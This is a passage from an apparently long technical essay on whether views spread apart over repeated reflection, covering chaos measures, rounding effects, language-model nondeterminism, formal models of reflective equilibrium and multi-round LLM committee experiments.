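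Choosing the window after seeing the data can produce a slope where none exists. A curve of twenty rounds contains 136 stretches of five or more consecutive rounds, and a researcher who searches for the straightest or steepest will often find one that looks convincing. Suppose spread does not change with length, and she measures it in a separate group of twenty runs at each of twenty lengths. The slope over any five neighbouring lengths has a standard error of 0.052 per round. If she divides the twenty lengths into four blocks of five and reports the steepest upward slope, it will average about +0.054 per round.

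Averaging rates from short runs also distorts the estimate of how long a system stays predictable. Researchers often take this time to be 1/λ, but Schreiber objects that the inverse of an average is not the average of the inverses. Suppose the gap grows at 0.1 per round in one pair of runs and at 0.9 in another. At the average rate of 0.5, a gap would take two rounds to grow by a factor of e. The actual times are 10 rounds and about 1.1 rounds, which average about 5.6.

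### Heartbeats and animal populations

Schreiber examined 2,000 intervals between the heartbeats of a healthy person, far more readings than a study of reflection is likely to have. Stretches of the record that began almost alike soon diverged, and the gap between them grew quickly before levelling off. No part of this growth curve was straight on a logarithmic axis, and any slope he assigned would have depended heavily on the range of distances and on how many past beats he used to define a state. The gap did not grow like a simple random walk either. He suggests that the time it takes to double, measured with fixed settings, might still help to compare patients, even if it has little to do with instability in the heart.

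Ecologists have tested methods for detecting chaos on short, noisy series. According to the science magazine Cosmos, Tanya Rogers of NOAA Fisheries, a US government agency, led a study in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* that simulated series from dozens of models known to be chaotic, periodic or random. The series were as short as ecological records, with 25 to 250 points, and included both counting errors and random disturbances to the populations, which correspond to reading noise and reflection noise. Three of the six methods were unreliable, and her team used the other three on 172 real records of wild populations.

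Earlier studies had typically found that chaos was rare in animal populations. Stephan Munch, one of Rogers's co-authors, told Cosmos that the length of a series makes a big difference to detecting chaos. Failing to find chaos in a short series is therefore weak evidence against it. A series of sixteen rounds of reflection is shorter than any in these simulations, so the three methods that passed may not work on it.

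### Surrogate data and the 0–1 test

*Surrogate data* are artificial series that share some features of the real one but lack the structure the researcher is looking for. The simplest way to make them is to shuffle the readings, which keeps their values but destroys their order. A stricter method keeps the strength of every frequency in the series but randomizes the timing of the peaks, which preserves the correlations between one reading and the next. The researcher computes the same statistic, such as a prediction error, for the real series and for 19 surrogates. If the real series were no different in kind from the surrogates, its value would be the most extreme of the twenty, in the direction she specified beforehand, only 5 percent of the time.

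She can use surrogates to test whether a set of moral runs spreads like a random walk. She shuffles the order of each run's round-to-round changes and adds them up again from the same start. Each shuffled run ends where the original did, but the shuffled runs may spread at a different pace on the way. If spread grew exponentially, most of the large changes came late, so the real curve should lie below the shuffled ones in the middle rounds. A random walk should show no consistent difference. The two-basin rule would give the same result as chaos, since its growth also starts slowly and speeds up.

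Surrogates also suit reflection poorly because most tests that use them assume *stationarity*, meaning that the statistical behaviour of a series does not change over time. A rating that begins at 50, falls to 20 and stays there is not stationary. The method that randomizes timing treats the record as if it started again after the last reading, which adds a jump from 20 back to 50. The surrogates may then differ from the real run only because it started and ended at different ratings. A run of sixteen readings also gives this method only seven timings to randomize.

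Even a clear difference would not establish chaos, because a system can be nonlinear without being deterministic. One example is a run that random disturbances push back and forth between two basins. Schreiber complains that the literature is full of claims that a system must be deterministic because it is not linear.

The *0–1 test*, which Georg Gottwald and Ian Melbourne introduced in 2004, checks for chaos in a single run, without measuring the distance between runs. The researcher treats the run's ratings as the lengths of steps on a flat surface and turns by a fixed angle before each step. Ratings that repeat regularly keep the path within a limited area for almost any angle, while chaotic ratings make it wander off like a random walk. She computes M(n), the average squared distance between points n steps apart on the path, and then K, the correlation between n and M(n). She takes the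 median K over about a hundred angles, which is close to 0 for regular motion and close to 1 for chaos.

Random noise also makes the path wander. Suppose a model's rating stays at 50, but reading noise scatters the recorded ratings around 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points. Once the researcher subtracts the average, M(n) rises by 25 for each extra step, and K is close to 1. The test would classify the run as chaotic even though the model had stopped reconsidering its rating. Before accepting that result, the researcher would need to rule out noise, for example with surrogates.

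The test also needs long records. The usual advice is to compute M(n) only for n up to a tenth of the number of readings, because few independent stretches remain beyond that. Sixteen rounds therefore allow only n = 1, and a correlation needs at least two points. A model that reflected for 500 rounds would provide fifty values of n. But the researcher would have to discard the early rounds, when the model's view was still settling, because the test describes only motion on the attractor, the set of views the model ends up moving within.

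## What changes when the states are words, votes or ratings?

The definition of the Lyapunov exponent assumes that two runs can start as close together as we like. On a 1-to-7 scale with whole-number answers, two different ratings are between 1 and 6 points apart, so a gap of 1 can double only twice, to 2 and then to 4. A whole-number scale from 0 to 100 allows six doublings. A yes-or-no vote allows none, because two runs either agree or disagree.

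Gaps of zero, which have no logarithm, also become more common, because on a coarse scale most pairs may agree in the early rounds. Averaging the gaps before taking the logarithm works better, because rounding errors tend to cancel. Suppose two runs would stand at 4.45 and 4.55 on a continuous scale. Their whole-number ratings are 4 and 5, so the gap looks ten times too large. But if the underlying positions are spread evenly across the scale, only one in ten pairs that far apart will round to different numbers, and the other nine will show a gap of 0. The average over many pairs is therefore 0.1, the true gap. With only twenty pairs, the average would be noisy, because about two of them would have a nonzero gap.

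### Why finitely many states end in a cycle

*Quantum dynamical entropies for discrete classical systems* points out that the Lyapunov exponent of any system with finitely many states is zero, because the exponent describes behaviour over unlimited time. A deterministic run of such a system must eventually repeat itself. If there are seven possible states, the run returns to an earlier one by its seventh step. The same state always leads to the same future, so the run then repeats the same cycle, which may be a single state.

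Rounding can therefore turn a chaotic rule into one that settles. The table applies the chaotic rule from earlier sections to ratings from 0 to 100, with each new rating rounded to a whole number:

new rating = 4 × rating × (100 − rating) / 100.

| Step | Start at 29 | Start at 30 | Start at 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 84 | 86 |
| 2 | 59 | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 42 | 15 | 0 |
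| 6 | 97 | 51 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 42 | 0 | 0 |

The run from 29 repeats 97, 12 and 42 forever, while the runs from 30 and 31 settle at 0. A difference of one point, the smallest the scale allows, can therefore put two runs in different basins. In their review of predictability, Boffetta and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty. In a discrete system, even the smallest possible change can move a state to a different attractor, whereas a small enough change to a typical state of a continuous system leaves it on the same one.

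A rating is only part of a run's state, though, and the full state may have too many possible values for any experiment to reach the cycle. Boffetta and colleagues estimate that, for a rule picked at random, the cycle's typical length is about the square root of the number of states. That is about 10 rounds for 101 possible ratings, and about 1,000 rounds for the 1,048,576 combinations of twenty yes-or-no judgments. A reasoner making those twenty judgments could behave irregularly throughout a sixteen-round study.

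Specialists disagree about whether to call this chaos. In *Chaotic Dynamics of Binary Systems*, Waelbroeck and Zertuche describe views ranging from the claim that a finite system can't even be approximately chaotic to a definition that requires only sensitivity to the starting point and cycles that lengthen exponentially as the system grows. They would extend the concept to discrete systems. Boffetta and colleagues found that a rounded version of a chaotic rule resembled the original only for a time proportional to the logarithm of the number of grid points. Each time a rating scale is made ten times finer, the resemblance would therefore last the same number of extra rounds.

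### Beetles come in whole numbers

Henson, Costantino and colleagues (2001), in *Lattice Effects Observed in Chaotic Dynamics of Experimental Populations*, studied how real populations are affected by the fact that animals come in whole numbers. They first illustrated the effect with a standard model in which crowding reduces the survival of offspring. If x is the number of animals and the habitat has size 5, the next generation has 17 × x × e^(−x/5) animals. Without rounding, the model is chaotic. It has an equilibrium at about 14.2 animals, but small departures from it grow by a factor of about 1.8 per generation. With rounding, 14 animals produce 14.47, which rounds to 14, so the population stays at 14 instead of moving further from the equilibrium.

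A larger habitat holds more animals, so each animal matters less. The rounded model settles into a cycle of 13 generations in a habitat of size 10 and 117 generations in one of size 300, where it looks much like the chaotic original. The cycle doesn't lengthen steadily with habitat size, since it lasts two generations at size 2, the smallest in the example, while the population doesn't fluctuate at size 5.

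Henson and colleagues then studied laboratory cultures of flour beetles under conditions where a continuous model predicted chaos. The whole-number version of that model predicted a cycle of six two-week steps. In a 304-week record, the counts alternated between stretches that looked chaotic and stretches close to that cycle, although the beetles had about ten million possible states. The cycle also appeared in the other two cultures. When Henson and colleagues added random variation to the whole-number model, it produced the same mixture. They identified the cyclic stretches by their resemblance to the predicted cycle, which leaves some room for judgment, but other ways of rounding the model predicted the same cycle.

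Rounding could stop a moral run in the same way if each round began from little more than the last whole-number rating. Suppose an objection would move a rating from 5 to 5.3 on the 7-point scale. The rating stays at 5 and the next round starts from there, so even ten objections of that strength have no effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same objection would move the rating by 5 points, and these shifts would add up from round to round. A researcher who finds a plateau on a coarse scale should repeat the experiment on a finer one. If the run keeps its whole transcript, earlier objections can still accumulate, and rounding may affect only the recorded ratings.

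A transcript also gets longer with each round. As long as nothing drops out of it, a run can never return to an earlier state, so the argument about cycles doesn't apply. The way one rating leads to the next also changes, even though the model stays the same. An objection that moves the rating at round 2 may do nothing at round 12, after the model has answered it five times. The usual exponent averages growth along a run, which assumes that one rule governs the whole run. With a transcript, growth at round 2 and growth at round 12 are different quantities, so the researcher should report them separately.

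### How two texts come apart

Jaca and colleagues studied what happens between a tiny change and the first different word. They used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that always chose the highest-scoring token, which made it deterministic. Their example prompts ask for a review of spacecraft propulsion and an account of how childhood shapes personality, so the results concern text in general, not moral conclusions. They altered the numbers that represent the prompt by a total of 0.00035 or 0.0004. Rounding errors would have hidden a much smaller change, and a much larger one would have changed the first word.

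In about 90 percent of pairs, the two runs wrote identical text at first and differed only in the model's internal numbers. That difference sometimes shrank, which made the finite-time exponent negative. Eventually it became large enough to change which token had the highest score. From then on, the runs had different texts to continue, and the distance between them jumped and soon levelled off. The other 10 percent of pairs followed different patterns.

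An exponential curve fitted these distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues preferred the *time to first divergence*, the number of tokens until two runs first choose different tokens. They interpret shorter times as stronger chaos and count the sudden separations among several signs of chaos in the model. I think the separations are weak evidence of chaos, because two runs would also separate suddenly if one crossed a boundary between two stable continuations. The separations became smoother when the researchers compared the meaning of whole sentences instead of the model's internal numbers, so the abruptness depends partly on the distance measure.

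A language model uses *attention* to draw on earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. In their most useful experiment for the study of reflection, Jaca and colleagues restricted attention to a window of the most recent tokens and measured the time to first divergence.

- With a window of one token, nothing could carry the change forward, and the runs never separated.
- With very small windows, the altered prompt dominated the first few choices, and the runs separated almost at once.
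- With medium windows, the runs never separated. The unaltered context outweighed the change at first, and once the window held only newly written, identical tokens, the altered prompt was out of reach.
- With large windows, the altered prompt stayed within reach, and the runs separated late.

So whether a small difference lasts depends on what the model can still read. If a model reflecting on the promise had to replace its transcript with a short summary after every round, two wordings might lead to the same summary and then to identical conclusions. The conclusions would converge because the summary left out the difference in wording, and a short enough summary might also leave out the question.

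The experiment described earlier makes the moment of separation easier to understand. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai displaced a committee model's internal state, and its text changed only where the top two tokens were nearly tied. This contrast held even without the two largest displacements, with the text changing in 142 of 3,840 trials at near-ties and in 0 of 1,920 elsewhere. Before displacing anything, they replayed the calls unchanged, and all 1,280 replays gave the original text.

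The direction of the displacement also mattered. Displacements that narrowed the gap between the top two tokens changed the text in 43 percent of trials, while those of the same size that widened it did so in 2.5 percent. Near-ties were also much more sensitive in five other policy scenarios, with the text changing in 542 of 3,640 trials at near-ties and 3 of 1,820 elsewhere. We know much less about the later effects of a changed word. A few of the altered discussions ended in a different decision, but Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued only discussions whose text had already changed, and they do not estimate how often this happens.

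Much smaller disturbances occur in ordinary use. Khan and Navin Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, gave a small model mathematics and science questions and had it always choose the top token. Repeating the computation in the same way gave the same text for all 60 prompts. Processing prompts in groups of four, which should make no difference in exact arithmetic, changed 104 of 150 answers because the computer rounded its sums differently. Across three such changes of method, 296 answers changed, and each first differed at a position where the top two scores were at most 0.375 apart. About 11 percent of positions were that close. A researcher who always takes the top token may therefore still see some variation between runs if the service groups her requests differently each time.

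### What to measure instead

Researchers can count events instead of estimating a rate from tiny gaps. For example, they can count the time until a pair first diverges. Some pairs never do, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives these an infinite time, which makes an average useless. A better summary is the share of pairs still identical at each length. In one comparison by Khan and Navin Kumar R, 68 percent of texts were still identical after 64 tokens and 40 percent after 128. If the chance of separating were the same at every token, 46 percent would have been identical at 128. With 150 prompts, the difference between 40 and 46 percent could easily be chance.

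The time to first divergence can also provide a version of the initial-size test. A hidden difference that stays the same size changes a token only where the top two scores are close enough for it to reverse their order. Making the difference ten times smaller leaves about one tenth as many such places, so runs that separated after 100 tokens on average would separate after about 1,000. If the hidden difference instead doubles every 20 tokens, starting ten times smaller delays separation by only about 66 tokens. Boffetta and colleagues use the same contrast to define chaos for discrete systems. They call a system chaotic if the time to the first error grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the size of the disturbance, and regular if it grows as a power of 1/ε.

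Existing experiments on language models don't show which law applies. Jaca and colleagues mostly used changes between 0.00025 and 0.0005, too narrow a range to tell. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), over 90 percent of a reasoning model's answers to mathematics problems diverged with coarse arithmetic, compared with only 2.2 percent with precise arithmetic, where they usually diverged much later. Smaller errors therefore delay divergence, but either law would predict that.

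The first word that differs between two runs may be trivial, so a study of moral conclusions also needs to measure the share of runs that change their verdict. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models with two formats for storing numbers. In one model with three billion parameters, 82 percent of outputs differed, but on a set of school mathematics problems only 19 percent of final answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Different derivations can converge on the same correct answer. Moral reasoning may not converge in this way, so for the broken promise, the share of verdicts that change could be closer to the share of outputs that differ.

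The researcher sorts each endpoint into "the promise binds" or "the promise lapsed" and measures the share of pairs of wordings that disagree. If unrelated runs split evenly between the verdicts, half of all pairs disagree by chance, so the share levels off at 50 percent. If 90 percent of the runs say the promise binds, it levels off at 18 percent. The measure is also crude, because a move from 49 to 51 may change the verdict while a move from 51 to 99 doesn't. Estimating a small share takes many pairs, since one disagreement in twenty pairs is compatible with a true rate from 0.1 to 25 percent.

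A third measure comes from *Boolean networks*, systems of many elements that are each on or off and whose next states depend on the present states of a few others. *Perturbation propagation in random and evolved Boolean networks* (2009) describes the procedure, which is to start two copies of a network in the same random state, switch some elements in one copy, update both copies once, and count the elements that now differ. A small difference that grows on average in one step tends to spread through the network, and one that shrinks tends to die out.

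Luque and Solé, in *Lyapunov Exponents in Random Boolean Networks*, calculate the average growth for random networks. Each element takes input from K others, so a switched element affects K others on average. If a share p of the entries in the elements' rules are "on", an affected element changes its next state with probability 2p(1 − p), the chance that two randomly chosen entries differ. One difference therefore becomes 2p(1 − p)K differences, and the exponent is

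λ = ln[2p(1 − p)K].

With K = 3 and p = 0.5, one difference becomes an average of 1.5 after one step, and λ is about 0.41 per step. With p = 0.9, it becomes 0.54, and the difference dies out. Luque and Solé accept that strict chaos is impossible in a finite network, and call a network chaotic if switching one element can affect a sizeable share of it.

Suppose a run holds thirty yes-or-no judgments about cases related to the promise, and reconsiders each one every round in light of three others. Under the same formula with p = 0.5, one changed judgment leads to about five after five rounds, and the number levels off at eleven or twelve. Changes can die out when judgments depend on strict conditions. *The Influence of Canalization on the Robustness of Boolean Networks* (2016) examines networks in which each element has five inputs and some inputs can settle the outcome regardless of the others.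 Small differences vanish on average when an element is on for only 1 or 3 of the 32 possible combinations of inputs. A reasoner who calls breaking a promise wrong only if five separate conditions all hold would likewise tend to reach the same verdict after a change in one of them.

To apply this to a language model, the researcher could record its answers to the thirty cases, change one answer in a copy of the transcript, run both versions for another round and compare all thirty answers. She should also follow some pairs for several rounds without resetting them, because one-step growth can be temporary, as in the earlier example of ratings and unweighed considerations. She also needs to rerun identical copies of the transcript. If those already differ in 1.2 answers on average after one round, an average difference of 1.5 after a deliberate change is hardly evidence that differences grow.

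## What do formal models of reflective equilibrium predict?

In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Informal descriptions of the method don't specify which should change when the two conflict, so they predict little about the spread of conclusions. A computer model has to include a rule for resolving these conflicts.

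Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built the best-studied model. It has a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, including the negation of each, and a fixed list of valid arguments that link them. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts. It can leave sentences open, and its commitments can conflict indirectly, but it can't accept both a sentence and its negation. Its *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. The agent tries to raise a score,

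Z = αA × A + αS × S + αF × F,

where the three weights add up to 1. With N sentences, not counting negations, the three aims are:

- **Account**, A = 1 − (a/N)², measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The number a rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the agent has not accepted.
- **Systematicity**, S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², rewards a theory with few principles (p) and many consequences (c, which includes the principles).
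- **Faithfulness**, F = 1 − (f/N)², falls with the number f of starting commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed.

The agent first chooses the theory with the highest score for its current commitments, then the commitments with the highest score for that theory, and repeats these steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. When several options tie for the highest score, the agent keeps its current choice if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

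*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) gives a moral example. An agent believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone implies the first and third judgments and contradicts the second.

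With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the best theory is the fourth sentence alone, which scores 0.942. A theory that lists the three judgments scores 0.909. The agent then revises its commitments. Accepting the fourth sentence and reversing the agent's view of the diverted trolley scores 0.994, while the best option that keeps that view scores 0.966. So the agent comes to believe that the bystander must not divert the trolley, and stops revising.

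The weights can change this result. With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, which Freivogel also used in his simulations, the list of three judgments is the better first theory, scoring 0.946 against 0.926. The agent then rejects the fourth sentence and stops at a score of 0.95, still believing that the bystander may divert the trolley. The first run's final state would score 0.994 under these weights too, but the agent can't reach that state because it changes its theory and its commitments in turn, and any change to only one of them lowers the score.

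### Why every run stops

Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run reaches a fixed point. Since the agent keeps its current theory or commitments whenever they are among the best, every change raises the score, so a run can't return to an earlier state. The number of possible states is finite (seven sentences allow 3⁷, or 2,187, sets of commitments), so the changes must eventually stop.

D(T) stays constant once the last run has stopped, so spread in this model can't grow forever, cycle or fluctuate chaotically. But the final spread can be above zero even when every run starts from the same position, as in another example with seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The agent starts by accepting 3 to 7, and its weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

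The table follows one run. To measure the spread, suppose twenty runs start identically and half go each way at the tie in step 1. Freivogel's measure of the distance between two runs adds 2 for each sentence accepted in one and rejected in the other, and 1 for each sentence accepted or rejected in one and left open in the other, then divides the total by its maximum, 14.

| Step | Revision | Score | Spread of commitments |
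|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theory: adopts 2 and 3 as principles | 0.970 | 0 |
| 2 | Commitments: accepts 2, rejects 1, reverses 4 | 0.987 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Theory: drops 3 | 0.991 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Commitments: drops 3 | 0.992 | 0.38 |
| 5 and 6 | None | 0.992 | 0.38 |

At step 1, a theory consisting of sentences 1 and 7 scores equally well, and the agents who pick it end with sentence 1 as their only principle. The noise floor therefore rises from zero to 0.38 in four steps and stays there. If the agents had started by rejecting sentence 6, there would have been no tie and all twenty would have ended with sentence 1. But rejecting sentence 6 is a real difference of opinion rather than a change of wording.

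Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested how far such behaviour depends on details of the model. They compared the original with three variants, described in their *Introduction*. The first replaces the squares in the three formulas with plain proportions, since nobody had given a reason for squaring. The second lets the agent change its view of only one sentence at a time, because no real person compares every possible theory. The third makes both changes. They ran each of the four versions on the same 144,000 combinations of arguments, starting commitments and weights, with pools of six to nine sentences.

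Freivogel and Cacean report in *General Ensemble Properties* that agents who could consider every option often changed their commitments only once before stopping. Agents who changed one sentence at a time needed many more steps, and the number rose with the size of the pool. Their random choices also split runs into more branches, but at many weights most branches ended at the same fixed point. A tie can therefore split runs permanently or temporarily, and when the split is temporary, the spread would rise and then fall.

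### Do runs from different starts agree?

Freivogel used the original model to test whether reflective equilibrium brings people closer together. His sentences were symbols with random arguments between them, so the results concern the procedure philosophers recommend for ethics, not moral conclusions. He generated 13,000 sets of arguments among seven sentences, and two random starting points for each. He counted an endpoint only if it was the highest-scoring state and its theory implied all of its commitments and nothing else. About half of the 26,000 starting points (13,621) led to at least one such endpoint.

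Of these, 77 percent led to only one endpoint, regardless of how ties were broken. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to only one endpoint, but the two endpoints were the same in only 27 percent of those pairs.

For a less demanding test of agreement, Freivogel looked at all the pairs in which both starts led to at least one such endpoint. He first asked whether someone could accept both agents' commitments without contradiction, which was true of 7 percent of pairs at the start and 31 percent at the end. The rise is partly due to agents removing their own contradictions, since a self-contradictory start is incompatible with everything and the endpoints he counted are all consistent. His second measure, similarity, is 1 minus the distance used in the table above, so it measures the spread directly. He repeated the comparison with other weights.

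| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | Same endpoint from two starts | Compatible pairs, start and end | Spread, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.41, 0.33 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.54, 0.43 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.47, 0.41 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.44, 0.43 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.46, 0.45 |

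Spread falls in every row, but only slightly in the last two. Freivogel attributes the fall to systematicity, which leaves the agents fewer attractive theories to choose from. Faithfulness seems to matter at least as much. The third and fourth rows have the same weight on systematicity, but spread falls by 0.06 when the weight on faithfulness is 0.10 and by only 0.01 when it is 0.25.

Freivogel and Cacean found an extreme form of this in the variants without squares. As they explain in their *Summary*, if faithfulness outweighs account, the agent never gives up a starting commitment, so two agents who start with opposite views on a sentence still hold them at the end. If account outweighs faithfulness, the theory always ends up fitting the commitments exactly. The researcher's choice of weights therefore largely determines how much the runs can converge.

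They mostly tested whether runs reached the best state and a consistent one, not whether runs from different starts agreed, so their results don't directly confirm Freivogel's. They concluded that performance depends heavily on the weights and the arguments, that no variant is best overall, and that their figures can't be used to predict results for larger pools. A philosopher's reconstruction of one famous article on the trolley problem has 25 sentences, so the original model's agent would have to compare about 850 billion sets of commitments at every revision.

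Freivogel also left out the runs that ended in a poorer state. He argues that critics can't use a method's failures to reach equilibrium as evidence against it. That is reasonable for judging what the method justifies, but a curve of spread against length of reflection would have to include those runs, and their conclusions may be further apart.

### Agents who take cases one at a time

In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, an agent accepts or rejects cases one by one, as its principle requires, instead of considering all the options at once. A case is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 cases. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features in which another case can differ and still fall under the principle. If a case comes with an intuition that conflicts with the principle, the agent can move the central case, change the tolerance, ignore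 the intuition or postpone the case. Every run reaches an equilibrium because the agent never reverses a verdict and considers no case more than twice.

Ten agents that started with different principles reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same principle made agreement more likely, and agents often agreed if they also met the cases in the same order, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases, shared the same habits for resolving conflicts and ranked the features the same way. Even then they could disagree, because an agent might follow its usual strategy in 94 percent of conflicts and another strategy in the rest, and each choice limits the changes it can make later.

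The number of equilibria also rose with the share of cases that came with intuitions, which Baumgaertner and Lassiter varied from 2 to 100 percent. More intuitions create more conflicts, and so more points at which agents can diverge. This is the closest they come to plotting spread against the amount of deliberation, although they counted distinct endpoints instead of measuring the distances between them. The endpoints were usually not close together. Agents who dealt with conflicts mainly by adjusting their tolerance agreed more often, but some of them ended up accepting no cases.

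Much of the apparent conflict between these results and Freivogel's comes from where the runs start. His pairs began far apart and could converge, whereas agents who share a starting principle can only separate. The same process can produce both results, as in the earlier example of noise with a pull toward a centre, where distant runs approached each other and identical ones drifted apart. The studies also measure different things. Only about a quarter of Freivogel's pairs ended at exactly the same point, so ten of his agents would probably have reached several different endpoints too.

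The models also differ in ways that should affect how far agents converge. Freivogel's agent can revise everything at once in favour of a simple theory, and chance matters only when options tie. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agent has no preference for simplicity, can't undo early verdicts, and resolves every conflict partly at random. Each of these differences should make the endpoint of Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agent depend more on its path. However, they warn against judging one model by the other, because the two models represent different versions of the procedure.

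### Does a method with many endpoints justify anything?

Critics have argued since the 1970s that reflective equilibrium justifies too little because different people can reach different equilibria. Peter Singer was among the first. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that even people who follow the method impeccably may reach very different views, and that a good method should make their views converge. Sem de Maagt suspects that there could be as many outcomes as starting points, which would make the method a form of "anything goes".

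Freivogel tested the suspicion that reflective equilibrium can justify any position by running the model from all 2,186 possible non-empty starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. The median number of starting points that led to an equilibrium of the kind he counts was 870, and the median number of different equilibria was 22. He concludes that the method is pluralist, meaning that it can justify several positions, but that it rules out far too many for the suspicion to be right.

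The critics have a stronger case at the level of single sentences. In all 30 sets of arguments, every sentence and its negation each belonged to some equilibrium. Freivogel replies that this comes from combining people with very different starting points. Only 8 of 30,879 single starting points led to a group of equilibria that included every sentence and its negation. He adds that people who discover such disagreement should treat it as a reason to reflect further. Further reflection may well narrow the differences, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared information would agree more readily, but neither model lets agents talk to each other.

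The dispute depends on what justification requires. If a method must lead everyone who follows it to the same answer, the simulations support the critics, because most pairs of starting points led to different answers. If it only needs to exclude most positions and give each person reasons for the one she reaches, they support Freivogel. But excluding most positions does little to help someone decide whether to keep her promise to a dead friend if one permitted position implies that she should and another implies that she shouldn't.

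### What the models leave out

Both models fix the whole topic from the start. Agents in the second model meet cases gradually, but the cases come from a fixed set of 32, and no agent thinks of a new argument. A real run can settle for ten rounds before an objection reopens the question, so spread could jump after a long plateau. These models rule out such a jump because a run that has stopped never restarts.

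Agents don't forget in the first model either. The faithfulness term compares every new set of commitments with the original one, so the original set influences the agent throughout. Freivogel and Cacean point out that without this term, every theory with a single principle, together with its consequences, gets the highest possible score. If an agent forgot its original commitments, the score would therefore not favour any of these theories over another.

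The only noise is random choice at ties or conflicts. If an agent's judgments also shifted slightly at random after it reached equilibrium, some runs would leave their fixed points and might cross into other basins of attraction. Spread could then keep fluctuating, or rise slowly for a long time as runs that had agreed moved apart.

The models can therefore produce spread that rises, falls, or rises and then falls, but it always ends in a permanent plateau. They are also too small to show sustained exponential growth. With nine sentences, the smallest difference between two agents is one sentence that one accepts and the other leaves open, and this difference can double only four times before it reaches the maximum. Agents who compare every option often stop after revising their commitments once, so there are too few rounds to estimate a growth rate.

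## What have language models shown over many rounds of discussion?

The agents in the formal models have nothing left to revise after a few steps, but a language model can keep producing arguments for as long as a researcher lets it. Several research groups have let models discuss questions over many rounds. Only Shimao and colleagues used the distance between runs at each round as their main measure, and they asked about policy, not morality.

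### Committees that separate

The twelve scenarios cover immigration, health, income, climate, speech and the governance of AI, and each offers three policy options. In every round, each of the five agents reads the scenario, a table of the committee's current state and a window of earlier arguments, then writes its own argument and divides its support among the options. A run's position is the average of the five agents' divisions. Two committees that fully support different options are √2 (about 1.41) apart. D for twenty runs can't exceed 0.99, the value when the runs split as evenly as possible among the three options.

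In one arm of the study, Shimao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, on hardware they controlled. Exact reruns gave identical discussions. They ran each committee on twenty versions of the scenario: the original, ten rephrasings by an AI and nine versions that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

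The committees still moved apart. In the health scenario, rephrasing and reformatting each had this effect, whether or not the agents had assigned roles. The fitted slopes were positive in nearly all twelve scenarios. To see whether decisions changed too, the researchers measured the share of versions that did not lead to the most common decision. A share of 0.60 means that only eight of the twenty versions led to the most common decision. The share was especially high in one scenario each on health, income, speech and climate. This is good evidence that a trivial difference in wording can widen even when chance plays no part. It doesn't show how the difference widens, and the near-ties between words described earlier could be enough to cause it.

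The researchers also had the same agents judge once, without discussion. These single judgments often depended less on the wording than decisions made after twenty rounds, especially in the health, income and climate scenarios, though not in every setting. So some of the sensitivity to wording exists before any discussion, and discussion usually adds to it. The comparison is a rough assigned-length curve with only two lengths, and length is not the only difference between them, because the agents who judge once never read each other's arguments.

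The other arm used commercial models at temperature 0, where many users expect nearly the same answer every time. The researchers repeated the same prompt about twenty times, so D(T) here is the noise floor at each round. The table converts their slopes for the health scenario into growth over the 17 rounds from round 3 to round 20. The last column gives the exponent a for which a spread growing as T^a, where T is the round number, would have the same fitted slope. Over this window, that slope is 0.102 × a.

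| Committee | Slope per round | Growth from round 3 to 20 | Rounds to double | Equivalent power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5-fold | 31 | T^0.22 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5-fold | 13 | T^0.53 |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5-fold | 7 | T^0.93 |
| Mixed models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4-fold | 13 | T^0.51 |

Two of the committees nearly match the random walk described earlier, which has a slope of 0.051 and a power of 0.5. The four slopes neither require exponential growth nor rule it out, since an exponential curve could have any of them. Only the shape of the curve could show whether growth is exponential, and the ceiling of 0.99 leaves little room to see that shape. A fivefold rise means that D was at most about 0.2 at round 3, and at the same rate it would reach the ceiling within another 17 rounds unless it had started below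 0.04.

The slopes are more useful for comparing committees. Assigning roles raised the slope when all the agents were copies of one model and lowered it when the models were mixed, so more diversity does not always mean more instability. Removing the chair, the agent that combines the arguments, lowered the slope in all five scenarios tested, most clearly in two. A chair may help the members of one committee agree while pushing different committees further apart.

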